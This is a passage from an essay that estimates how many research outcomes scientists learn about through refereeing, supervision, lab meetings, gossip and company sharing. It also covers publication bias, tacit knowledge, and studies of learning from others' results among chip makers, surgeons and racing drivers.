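Publons based its assumptions on general knowledge of the industry, not specific data. However, ScholarOne, software that journals use to handle submissions, recorded an average of 2.7 reviews for each manuscript that editors did not reject straight away, close to the 2.55 in the calculation. The low figure for most referees also fits the amount they publish. If 55 published papers require 255 reviews, each requires about 4.6. A scientist whose share of co-authored papers comes to half a paper a year, roughly the rate among the American health-sciences staff described earlier, would need to write only 2.3 reviews a year to cover her share.

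Most scientists meet far fewer results by refereeing than by reading. Even the busiest referees see about 19 manuscripts a year, while the median reader sees about 80 new articles. But these referees spend 142 hours a year refereeing, about as long as American academics spent on all their article reading in 2005. They also read differently, because they have to look for reasons why the result might be wrong. In Publons' survey, a third of respondents said keeping up with research in their field was one of their two main reasons for refereeing.

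How often a scientist referees depends partly on where she works. Publons compared eleven established research countries, such as the United States, Britain and Japan, with nine emerging ones, such as China, India and Brazil. Researchers in the established countries wrote 1.95 reviews per manuscript they submitted, while those in the emerging countries wrote 0.66. Researchers in the emerging countries accepted a larger share of their invitations, so they seem to referee less mainly because editors ask them less often. Nearly all the editors on Publons worked in the established countries, and editors tended to choose referees from their own country.

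These counts cover only journals, so they miss most refereeing in machine learning. Conference organisers usually assign each referee a batch of papers with a shared deadline. Someone who referees five papers for each of two conferences a year reads ten manuscripts, nearly five times as many as most journal referees. If the conferences accept a quarter of submissions, seven or eight of those ten will be rejected. These loads are only an illustration, but they suggest that an active machine-learning researcher could learn a substantial share of her vicarious outcomes from refereeing. She also has less time to think about each paper when they arrive in batches.

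### What referees see in rejected work

Referees read some papers that never appear in the journal. Aczel and colleagues estimate that of every 100 submissions, editors reject 45 without review, reject another 25 after review and accept 30. They call these values speculative, but if they are roughly right, journals reject almost half of the manuscripts their referees read.

These manuscripts can teach her things that published papers usually can't. She may see a striking result from an experiment that lacks a necessary control, or a year of careful work on a question that nobody needed answered. An editor may also send her the other referees' reports, which show whether they noticed the same faults. Most referees report within a few weeks, so she can compare her judgement with theirs much sooner than she could learn whether her own project was a good choice.

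However, a rejected manuscript may still report a successful project, since an editor may turn down a sound paper because it doesn't suit the journal or because the result seems too minor. Many manuscripts go through review at several journals, and some of these are eventually published, so we shouldn't count every rejected manuscript as an outcome that readers miss. A referee who later reads the published version meets the same outcome twice. Referees also see few failed projects, because scientists seldom write them up.

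The referee also rarely finds out whether her advice was right. A journal's editors have little reason to follow a paper after rejecting it, so she would have to search for it herself, and it may have a new title and new experiments. ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, makes this easier by keeping rejected submissions and their reviews on a public website, but a referee still has to look for later versions and attempts to repeat the work.

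Suppose a referee advises against a paper because she thinks its method will fail on larger problems. If the editor agrees, she learns within a month or so that another expert shares her doubts. A paper showing whether the method fails on larger problems may not appear until three years later, and she has no reason to connect it with the one she refereed. Unless she does, she will remember her judgment as correct, even if she was wrong.

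## How many results come through students, colleagues and lab talk?

A supervisor may follow a student's project from the first idea to its success or failure, while a referee usually sees a project only when it is nearly finished. Everyone else in the laboratory hears about parts of the student's work. Scientists learn of far fewer outcomes this way than by reading, but they learn much more about each one. We can estimate the number of supervised projects fairly well because universities record their doctoral graduates, but hardly anyone has counted what scientists learn from talking to colleagues.

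### Students and postdocs

The average American engineering professor produces 7.8 PhDs in a career, according to Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*. Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, updated the calculation with data from 2006 to 2021. Their formula is

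PhDs per career = (PhD graduates in a year / professors) × 20,

where 20 years is the average length of a professor's career. The answer was 8.1, and their figures for computer science imply about seven to nine. Other disciplines ranged from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering, although some universities report environmental engineers under civil engineering, which distorts the highest figure. A professor who supervised at the average rate for 31 years would produce about 13 PhDs.

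These counts leave out postdocs. They also leave out students who quit without a degree, some of them probably because their projects failed. In *Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015), 398 leaders of British biology groups reported having, on average, 3.0 doctoral students and 2.1 postdocs at the time. If a doctorate takes four years and a postdoc stays for three, such a group would take in 15 students and 14 postdocs over 20 years. Newer leaders have smaller groups. In *A survey of new PIs in the UK*, 80 per cent of respondents had at least one doctoral student, but half of the lecturers had no postdoc.

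We also need to know how many projects each person works on. At the rates estimated earlier, a doctoral student might finish one or two projects in cell biology and about seven in machine learning. In the table, we guess two to four per person, including abandoned projects.

| Over 20 years | US engineering professor | UK biology group leader |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 8 | 15 |
| Postdocs | no count | 14 |
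| Projects followed | 16–32, without postdocs' projects | 58–116 |

We can check the British estimate against publications. The leaders Cook and colleagues surveyed averaged 11.6 papers as first or last author in five years, which would be about 46 in 20 years at the same rate. With the earlier allowances for overlapping papers and abandoned work, that makes 52 to 104 projects. The two estimates agree well, although both depend on guesses.

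However, we can't add all these projects to the scientist's direct outcomes, because the upper estimates for a long career already include many of the ones she shared with students. *Consistent churn of early career researchers* (Boothby, Milojević and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the head of a research group has at least one student co-author on 60 per cent of her papers. Supervision therefore adds mainly the projects that students ran on their own.

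Most scientists have supervised few people or none. Boothby and colleagues found that half of the researchers publishing in the United States had published their first paper no more than five years earlier. A few supervisors, however, train hundreds of people. Diamandis (2022), in *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022*, reports training more than 250 people, 49 of whom obtained a PhD. The global-health researcher Marcel Tanner supervised 65 doctoral students and co-supervised another 235, according to *No Roots, No Fruits*, an account of his career.

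A mentor can also see many projects early in their own career. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally, had mentored about 50 people after four years in the field, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. Most came through MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to AI safety research. If each of them completed one project, Nanda saw about 50 outcomes through them, while doing three projects a year himself would have given him 12.

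These large numbers probably exaggerate how much the mentors learned, because nobody can follow 300 doctorates closely. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most famous supervisors are often the worst, partly because they have no time for their students. He was talking about the harm to students, but a supervisor who seldom meets them also learns little from their projects.

### Why a supervised project shows more than a paper

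Suppose a student and her supervisor discuss five possible projects. They reject three, spend four months on the fourth before abandoning it, and then publish a paper on the fifth. A reader learns about one successful project, but the supervisor also knows about the other four, why the fifth looked worse than the fourth at the start, and what changed their minds. For the two projects they tried, the supervisor can also compare the results with what she expected at each decision.

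The supervisor also hears about practical trouble that the paper will probably leave out. *The Cycle of Doubt* (2025), a study of how laboratory scientists cope with failures in producing data, describes how sample preparation, chemical synthesis and instrument work can all go wrong in unexpected ways. After each failure, the scientist must decide what to try next. A supervisor who meets her student every week will hear about many of these decisions while both are still unsure what went wrong.

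Some failed projects look like successes in print. Dunbar's *How scientists think* mentions a molecular biology project that led to two publications, although the scientists never achieved their goal of finding out what one component of a gene does. The head of the laboratory knew that the project had not met its goal, but a reader who knew only the two papers would probably count it as a success.

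Still, a supervisor mostly sees the project through the student's reports. A student may hide a careless mistake or a week of doing nothing. A supervisor who chose the problem may also prefer to blame a failure on how the student carried out the work.

### Lab meetings

People who don't supervise anyone can follow their colleagues' projects at lab meetings. Dunbar, a psychologist, spent a year in four leading laboratories at an American university. In each one, the head, postdocs, students and technicians met every week to hear one of the group present recent work and to question it. Dunbar collected data on 19 projects by taping the meetings, interviewing the presenters before and after, and reading drafts of papers and grant proposals. He made the meetings his main source because they gave a fuller record than interviews, notebooks or papers, and because the scientists often couldn't remember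 the steps by which an idea had developed.

Dunbar describes ten projects in three of the laboratories. Six led to discoveries or major publications, one produced two papers without reaching its goal, one failed, and two made little progress while he was there. Readers would probably hear about seven of the ten, whereas colleagues could learn about all of them. These were eminent laboratories, so projects elsewhere may well fail more often.

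*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) gives the best available count of what people hear at lab meetings. This later paper covers twelve meetings in three molecular biology laboratories, probably from the same fieldwork. Presenters reported 417 results from 165 experiments in 28 projects, or about 35 results, 14 experiments and two or three projects per meeting.

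If the lab met 48 times a year, someone who attended every meeting would hear about 660 experiments. Eight colleagues working at the pace of the cell biologist described earlier would run only about 380, counting repeats. These molecular biologists may have worked faster, or they may have presented some experiments more than once. Twelve meetings are also too few for a precise annual estimate.

More than half of the results, 223 of the 417, contradicted the scientists' predictions. Dunbar and a student found a similar share in four meetings at one laboratory, where 22 findings were expected and 18 were unexpected. Another 30 came from exploratory experiments, for which the scientists had made no prediction. The group discussed the unexpected findings far more, in 176 exchanges compared with 23 about the expected ones. People at lab meetings therefore hear about many wrong predictions by experienced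 colleagues, which they would seldom find in journals.

It often took more than one meeting to learn what an unexpected result meant. Fugelsang and colleagues report that the scientists first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 results that contradicted their predictions. They followed up 154 of the 223, and 84 recurred. The scientists then offered theoretical explanations for 51 of those 84 and still blamed the method for the other 33. Someone who attended meetings all year could therefore hear the group drop an explanation that a one-time visitor might have left with.

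There is some evidence that scientists use what they learn from their laboratory's earlier experiments. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, such as a comparison between a problem with one virus and a solution that had worked for another. Forty of them compared two things in the same organism, and 31 of those referred to a specific earlier case. In 22 of the 31, that case was an experiment from the speaker's own laboratory. Some of these experiments were presumably the speaker's own, so the count doesn't measure exactly how much people learned from colleagues. When Dunbar interviewed people after the meetings, they rarely remembered the analogies, so scientists may underestimate how much they use earlier results.

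Most of these results concern single experiments, but a laboratory member also sees whole projects end. If a doctoral student has eight colleagues who each finish a project every three years, she will see about 13 of their projects finish in five years, compared with one or two of her own. At the rates of abandonment assumed earlier, she will also see them give up between 7 and 26 others. These are guesses based on the size of the laboratories and the pace of work in cell biology. Once she heads a laboratory, she will supervise most of the projects she hears about at its meetings, so we shouldn't count them again.

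### Gossip and seminars

Scientists also hear about failures from people outside their own group. A chemist who mentions a planned reaction over dinner at a conference may learn that another laboratory tried it for a year and gave up. This could save her a year of work, and she couldn't have read about the attempt if the laboratory never published it. People share failures in conversation because it takes a minute, while writing one up takes weeks and brings little credit.

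Nobody seems to have counted how many results a scientist hears about from students, colleagues and lab talk. The 2012 reading survey covered informal discussion only of news that also appeared in an article, so it missed unpublished failures, which are the main reason to count gossip separately.

If a scientist hears one informative story of an unpublished failure each month, she will hear 12 a year and about 370 over 31 years. The monthly rate is a pure guess, and the true figure could easily be three times as high or a third as high. It probably varies a lot between people, since a well-connected professor who goes to many conferences will hear more than a student who goes to one a year.

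Gossip also skews which outcomes a scientist hears about, because people repeat dramatic failures more often than dull ones. A scientist who hears the same story from three colleagues may count it as three separate attempts. The teller may not know whether a project failed because the idea was wrong or because the student was careless. A short conversation can settle this if the teller worked on the project, but once the story has passed through several people, nobody may be able to answer questions about it.

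Seminars are easier to count, but they probably add fewer new outcomes. A department that holds one each week in term might offer 30 a year. If a scientist attends half of them, she hears 15 talks a year, or about 465 over 31 years, though these figures are also guesses. Speakers mostly present work that they have published or soon will, so many of the outcomes overlap with her reading. She learns something extra when a speaker admits, in answer to a question, to having already tried an obvious alternative that the talk left out.

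### Results shared inside companies

Researchers in industry can often see colleagues' results that outsiders never will. In machine learning, a company can keep its code and the records of its training runs where other teams can examine them. Someone who wants to know why a method failed can look at the runs and ask the colleague who tried it. A company also has good reason to tell its teams about failures, because it pays for the computing time if another team repeats them.

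How much people share probably depends on the size of the company. Nanda told Wiblin that everyone in a startup can more or less know what is going on, but that an organisation of more than about 1,000 people needs structure and bureaucracy. He was talking about how companies make decisions, but the same limit must apply to following research. Some companies also restrict access to sensitive projects, so even researchers with many colleagues may not see many results.

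No company appears to have published how many internal results its researchers read, but we can estimate how many they could follow. In a team of ten where each person finishes a project every eight months, each member could see 13 or 14 of her colleagues' projects finish in a year. The biology student sees that many in five years, mostly because machine-learning projects take less time.

In a company with 200 researchers working at that pace, colleagues would finish about 300 projects a year. Spending half an hour on each would take 150 hours, about as long as a scientist spends reading articles in a year. With 1,000 researchers it would take about 750 hours, so most people would have to rely on managers and colleagues to tell them which results matter.

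## What does the published record leave out?

Someone who reads 80 new articles a year learns about 80 outcomes, but nearly all of them are successes, so she can't tell how often a given kind of project works. The articles also omit much of the know-how the work required, and she may not see why one group succeeded when another didn't.

### Studies that stay in the file drawer

The file drawer is the usual name for finished studies that nobody published, often because they found nothing. Publication bias means a study's chance of being published depends on its result. Diebold (2017), in *The latest on file drawer problem*, notes that this bias is hard to correct because we know little about how many studies go unpublished. To count them, we need a list of studies drawn up before the results came in.

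Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found such a list in the archive of TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. Researchers propose experiments, reviewers choose the best, and a survey firm runs them on a representative sample of American adults. The archive held 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues searched for a paper from each study and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 for which they found none. They could use 221 of the studies. They called a result strong if it supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if all or most went unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

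| | Null | Mixed | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 48 | 82 | 91 |
| Authors never wrote a paper | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| Authors wrote a paper but had not published it | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| Published | 21% | 49% | 62% |

Strong results were three times as likely as null ones to be published, mostly because authors didn't write up the null ones. Studies that were written up were published at similar rates whatever their results (10 of 17 null studies and 56 of 87 strong ones). In emails, 26 authors explained why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought that nobody would publish it, and nine had moved on to other work. The other two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Readers of those two papers would not learn about the earlier null results.

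A project that ends in a null result can still succeed by ruling out an idea that deserved testing. These studies were also unusually good, with samples large enough to detect the expected effects, and researchers had competed to run them. Researchers probably have less reason to write up a null result from a cheap survey of their own students.

Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, asked people who had applied to TESS between 2012 and 2018 what became of their proposals. Among those whose experiments TESS ran, 28 per cent of people with null results had not written a paper, compared with 65 per cent in the earlier study. Journals had accepted about four-fifths of the papers these researchers submitted, whether the main result was significant or null. The journal version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), suggests that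 researchers have come to value null results more.

However, some of the improvement may come from a change of categories. Moniz and colleagues asked only whether the main hypothesis had reached statistical significance, so they had no mixed group. If we combine the earlier study's mixed and null results, 32 per cent were never written up, only slightly more than the later study's 28 per cent. Some of those mixed results would have counted as significant in the later study, so the improvement was probably real, but smaller than the difference between the headline figures.

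The follow-up is also a rare check on how many projects scientists abandon. It covered 544 proposals, including 437 that TESS had turned down. About a quarter of the rejected applicants gave up the project, while most of the others went on with cheaper data. The percentages that Moniz and colleagues report imply that about 200 of the 544 proposals had led to a published paper by 2020, or 1.7 unpublished projects for each published one. If every paper submitted without success was published later, the ratio would fall to about 1.1. Both figures are within the range of 0.5 to 2 we assumed when counting direct outcomes, although survey experiments are quick to run and may be easier to drop than most projects.

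### How lopsided is the record?

We can express publication bias as a single number, *r*, which is how many times likelier a positive result is to appear than a null one. Then

(positive ÷ null) in print = *r* × (positive ÷ null) in fact.

For the TESS studies from 2002 to 2012, *r* was about 3. Other evidence points to a much larger figure. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports. For a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers, but in only 44 per cent of 71 registered reports.

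If registered reports show how often psychologists' hypotheses really succeed, then *r* is

(96 ÷ 4) / (44 ÷ 56) ≈ 31.

This is ten times the TESS figure, so unpublished studies are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Psychologists may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, which would lower the success rate. Ordinary papers can also leave out failures, because researchers can try several analyses and report the one that worked, or change the hypothesis after seeing the data. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations, the plans researchers file before a study, with the articles that followed. In about half of the studies, the article omitted at least one planned hypothesis, and in 18 per cent a hypothesis had changed direction.

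*It must be very hard to publish* used language models to extract the findings of about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. Fewer than 2 per cent of the articles that used statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts, and over 90 per cent highlighted significant ones. The study estimates that significant results are 10 to 100 times more likely than null results to be published. That estimate depends on assumptions about how often researchers get null results, whereas Franco and colleagues could count them. But TESS studies had passed a demanding review, so *r* could well be higher than 3 for ordinary work.

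All of this evidence comes from the social sciences, where a paper usually tests a stated hypothesis and a null result is easy to recognise. A chemist whose reaction yields brown sludge may not consider it a result. The broadest recent evidence is a Springer Nature survey of 11,069 researchers in 166 countries, which Emery, O’Donnell and Dhand (2025) describe in *The state of null results*. Just over half of the researchers said they had obtained null results. Of those who had, 68 per cent had shared some in some form but only 30 per cent had submitted any to a journal, so more than a third had shared them only by other routes, such as conferences and conversation.

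These are shares of people. The share of null results that researchers submit must be lower, because someone who has submitted one out of ten counts the same as someone who has submitted all ten. Researchers have some reason to be cautious about publishing null results. Of those who had done so, 72 per cent reported benefits such as new collaborations, but 20 per cent reported harm, such as damage to their career prospects.

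### Why successes alone can mislead

Suppose scientists carry out 100 projects of kind A, half of which succeed, and 100 of kind B, of which one in ten succeeds. If only successes appear in print, a reader sees 50 papers on A and 10 on B. She would see exactly the same papers if scientists had tried only 20 projects of kind B and half of them had succeeded. The number of papers is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, and she can't separate the two:

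10 = 100 × 0.1 = 20 × 0.5.

If B usually fails, she should avoid it unless a success would be very valuable. If people have merely neglected it, B could be an excellent choice, since it works as often as A and has less competition. So she could read every paper on both and still not know which to work on.

Even a few published failures change this a good deal. Suppose scientists publish 62 per cent of successes and 21 per cent of failures, as in the TESS studies. Out of 100 projects of each kind, the reader would see about 31 successes and 10 failures for A, and 6 successes and 19 failures for B. She would estimate the success rates at 75 and 25 per cent. Both are too high, since the true rates are 50 and 10 per cent, but she can tell that B is much riskier. If all the successes but only a thirtieth of the failures were published, she would see about two failures for A and three for B, and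 could easily miss those five papers or take them for badly run studies.

Some statisticians and psychologists worry less about the file drawer because they are asking how false positives arise. Simonsohn (2016), in *The file-drawer problem is unfixable, and that's OK*, argues that the real problem is p-hacking, which means trying different analyses of one study until something passes the threshold for significance. This makes it easy to get a positive result for a false idea. Without p-hacking, a researcher testing a false idea at the usual 5 per cent threshold would need 20 studies on average to get a positive result, and few people would run that many.

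This is a reasonable argument if we want to know whether published findings are true. But all 60 papers on A and B could be true, and a reader still couldn't tell from them which was the good bet and which was the bad one. Someone trying to learn research taste needs the success rate as well as the findings.

### What readers can infer from silence

Experienced readers know that failures are missing from the published record, and they can allow for this. Etz (2014) writes in *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?* that anyone who does serious research has experienced publication bias in their field and has probably contributed to it. If experienced readers notice that nobody has extended a method that caused great excitement three years ago, they may well conclude that several groups tried and failed.

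How much she can infer depends on what she knows about who tried. Suppose five laboratories attempt to extend the method. If it works, each has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding and, if it succeeds, a 60 per cent chance of having published by now, so each has a 48 per cent chance of producing a paper. The chance that none of them has is

(1 − 0.48)⁵ ≈ 4 per cent.

If the method doesn't work, silence is certain. When she knows that all five laboratories tried it, silence multiplies the odds that the method fails by about 26. But if she thinks there is an even chance that nobody tried, she would expect silence about 52 per cent of the time even if the method worked, and the factor falls to about 2.

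These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why well-connected scientists learn more from the same journals. Someone who has heard at a conference that five groups are working on a method can learn a lot when no papers appear. An outsider can't tell whether the method failed or nobody was interested. In the example of A and B, a specialist who knows that scientists started about 100 projects of kind B can work out that one in ten succeeded.

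Readers can also look for signs of selection within the published results. *P-curve* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014) tests for this using p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Results count as significant when *p* is below 0.05. If a set of studies is measuring a real effect, more of their significant p-values should lie near 0.01 than near 0.04. If there is no effect and nobody has p-hacked, the values should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. A reader who finds no excess of low values has reason to suspect that the published successes came from selective reporting. But the test needs a group of comparable studies, and it can't show how many projects people abandoned.

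When failures go unpublished, readers also can't see why they happened. A reader who correctly guesses that three laboratories failed learns to be wary of one method, but learns little about how to recognise the next bad one.

### What written instructions fail to convey

Even a full report of a success can leave out things that other scientists need. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, which they use but have not written down or cannot write down. Riding a bicycle is an example, since hardly anyone learns it from a description. The sociologist Harry Collins has studied how tacit knowledge passes between laboratories.

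*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is a study of attempts to copy a new gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The main difficulty was passing electricity evenly through the gas without causing a spark. The parts were fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members in depth. He later interviewed people at the North American laboratories that the British ones had learned from.

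Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or one of their own members had spent a period working there. They often needed several visits. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about.

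But the builders themselves often didn't know which details mattered. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the first laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the other British one.

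Collins admits that the case suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and the work was experimental. He also accepts that someone might reinvent the laser without help. Seven laboratories are a small sample, and those with good contacts may already have been more skilled. Still, people who had the papers repeatedly failed to build a working laser, which is good evidence that the papers left out something important.

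*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a harder case. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about 20 years, a team in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, a promising material for the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian results.

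To measure Q, an experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and times how long the vibrations last. Any energy that leaks into the thread or clamp makes Q look too low. A group in Glasgow visited Moscow for a week in 1998, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. The group did not measure a high Q during either visit. After he left, they spent three weeks trying twenty arrangements on a piece of sapphire he had given them, then learned that he had been wrong about its quality. They measured a Q of more than 100 million when he came back in June 1999.

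The Moscow team had published some of what the Glasgow group needed. Their book recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal, but it gave no amount, and the right amount is very hard to put into words. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. He used fine silk, while the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, and he kept the thread very short. A diagram in the book showed a short thread, but a reader could easily have assumed the drawing was simplified.

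He also tested with a poorer vacuum and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement, which halved the time the group spent pumping out air before each run. Above all, he was patient. He would go on making tiny adjustments for days, whereas the group had tended to accept a value after several runs gave the same answer.

Collins distinguishes five kinds of tacit knowledge. The table gives an example of each, drawn mostly from the two studies.

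| Kind | Why a reader doesn't get it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author keeps it back, or the journal has no room | Laser builders volunteered nothing to visitors |
| Mismatched salience | The author doesn't realise that others need telling | Chekhov used a very short thread |
| Ostensive | People have to see it, because words and pictures won't do | The right amount of grease on the thread |
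| Unrecognised | The author doesn't know that it matters | A laser worked because of a property of its transformer |
| Uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how | Speaking one's native language grammatically |

Longer and franker papers could give readers some of this knowledge. As a science advances, people also come to understand details they once copied without thinking. Collins says philosophers disagree about whether anyone could ever fully explain the last kind.

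Both studies are about technique, such as greasing a thread, rather than research taste, but technique affects what a scientist should conclude from a failure. If the Western laboratories had published every low measurement, readers might have decided that sapphire was a poor choice for the mirrors, when the measurements failed because people lacked the skill to make them. So a record that included every failure could still mislead people, unless it also helped them tell whether the idea or the execution was at fault.

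Collins proposes that experimenters report how many attempts a result took. For example, an experimenter might write that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes around seven runs. This would add a few sentences to a paper. Readers trying to repeat the work would know how long to persevere, and those choosing a project would know how often the method had failed before it worked.

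### Learning from old notebooks

Many of the missing failures survive in laboratory notebooks. Raccuglia and colleagues used theirs to train a machine-learning model to predict whether a given set of ingredients would form a crystal (*Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, 2016). According to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016), they gave the model data from nearly 4,000 experiments, including failed reactions transcribed from unpublished notes.

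The researchers then tested the model on reactions with new organic ingredients. The magazine ChemistryViews reports that the model's recommended reactions succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for experienced chemists. The model did just as well when the new ingredients were unlike the ones in its training data. It also yielded chemical principles that might explain why some reactions work, so the chemists could learn from the old failures too.

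This comparison doesn't show how much the failed reactions helped the model beat the chemists, because its advantage may have come partly or entirely from weighing thousands of records at once. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the failed reactions. They probably did help, since a model trained only on successes has no examples of how reactions that fail differ from those that work. AI systems that learn from published papers have the same problem when the papers omit what didn't work.

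The notebooks were useful partly because a reaction is small and its result is fairly clear. The chemists could list the ingredients and conditions and record whether a crystal formed. A notebook entry about an abandoned three-year project would need to explain why people chose it, what they expected and why they stopped, and few scientists write that down. Raber reports in *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions* that the Haverford team made its database public and hoped others would add their own failed reactions. Outside chemists would have to describe their failures carefully, since a reaction that failed only because of a dirty flask would teach the model to avoid ingredients that work.

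## How much does someone else's result teach, compared with one's own?

A typical researcher reads about 80 new articles a year and may finish only one project of her own. She learns less from the average article than from her own project, so to count both in one total, we need to know how many articles teach her as much as one project.

The learning weight expresses this as a fraction. Each project of her own has a weight of 1. If fifty articles teach her as much as one project, each article has a weight of 1/50, or 0.02. Her effective outcomes, *E*, are the sum over all her sources:

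*E* = *n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + *n*₃*w*₃ + …,

where *n* is the number of outcomes from a source and *w* is the weight of each.

The total is very sensitive to the weights. A year's reading is worth 0.8 of a project if each article has a weight of 0.01, and eight projects if the weight is 0.1. The right weight also depends on what she is trying to learn. She may learn almost as much from a paper as from her own project about whether a method works, but hardly anything about when to give up on one that is going badly. A single weight for research taste is therefore an average over very different decisions.

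### Outcomes that repeat each other

Twenty papers on one approach teach less than twenty papers on different approaches. If *m* outcomes all have a correlation of *r* with each other, they carry as much information as

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The formula comes from the statistics of averages. The average of *m* independent measurements, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/*m*. If every pair has a correlation of *r*, the variance rises to σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*m*, which is what a smaller number of independent measurements would give.

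For 20 papers on one approach, with *r* = 0.3, the result is

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20 / 6.7 ≈ 3.

More papers on the same approach add very little, because the total cannot exceed 1/*r*, or about 3.3. Five papers on each of four unrelated approaches would count as about nine, so a scientist can learn three times as much from them as from twenty papers on one approach.

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the true value surely varies a lot. It will be high when several laboratories use the same test data or start from the same mistaken assumption. A scientist's own projects also repeat each other, especially if she spends thirty years on one protein, so the discount applies to direct outcomes too. We apply the discount to the number of outcomes from each source before multiplying by the weight.

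### Chip makers, surgeons and racing drivers

Nobody seems to have measured learning weights for scientists. But there are estimates for other kinds of work where success is easier to score.

The simplest estimate comes from factories. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. Firms learned three times as much from making one more unit themselves as from another firm making one, so another firm's unit had a weight of about a third. They learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones. Even at that weight, each firm in an industry of ten equal firms would learn three times as much from the other nine together as from its own production.

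Surgeons show a more complicated pattern. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts who were learning to bypass blocked arteries while the heart was still beating. The data covered 6,516 operations between 1999 and 2009. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, which happened in about 3 per cent of cases. The study estimated how each earlier operation, by the surgeon or by colleagues at the same hospital, changed the odds that a later patient would die, adjusting for the patient's age and illnesses and for lasting differences between surgeons. The table converts these estimates into percentages.

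| One more earlier operation | Change in the odds of a later death |
|---|---|
| The surgeon's own patient survived | −0.7% |
| The surgeon's own patient died | +19% |
| A colleague's patient survived | No detectable change |
| A colleague's patient died | −3.5% |

On these figures, a surgeon learned about five times as much from a colleague's failure as from one of her own successes, and nothing measurable from a colleague's success. On average across survivals and deaths, she learned a little over half as much from a colleague's operation as from one of her own. The estimate for colleagues' failures is rather uncertain, since it was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

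KC and colleagues suggest that people blame their own failures on bad luck or a hard case, but blame other people's failures on what those people did. A surgeon who thinks a colleague made a mistake has a reason to find out what it was. A surgeon's own failures hurt her later performance less as she gained successes. The researchers' estimates imply that her failures would start to help after about 276 successful operations, but the surgeons averaged only 92 operations each during the study.

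KC and colleagues ask whether the pattern would hold where success is rare, as in the search for a cancer cure. Lapré and Cravey (2022), in *When Success Is Rare and Competitive*, tested this in Formula One, using 21,487 entries by 655 drivers between 1950 and 2017. Drivers won 4.5 per cent of the time, and their cars broke down 30 per cent. They learned from their own wins, their teammates' wins and their own breakdowns, but not from their own crashes and other driving errors. A teammate's win raised an average driver's chance of winning the next race by a relative 1.8 per cent, and a breakdown of the driver's own car raised it by 1.9 per cent.

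Comparing the estimates for wins gives a teammate's win about 0.7 times the weight of a driver's own, or 0.4 times after adjusting for the most successful teams. The weight may be this high because teammates drive identical cars and have a reason to share their settings, since both drivers' points count towards the team's championship. However, drivers who have won often may simply be better drivers, which would make their own wins look more instructive than they were. The difference between breakdowns and crashes also fits the idea about blame, because engineers can trace a breakdown to a faulty part without accusing the driver, whereas a driver who crashes can blame someone else.

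### Rocket launches and a statistical trap

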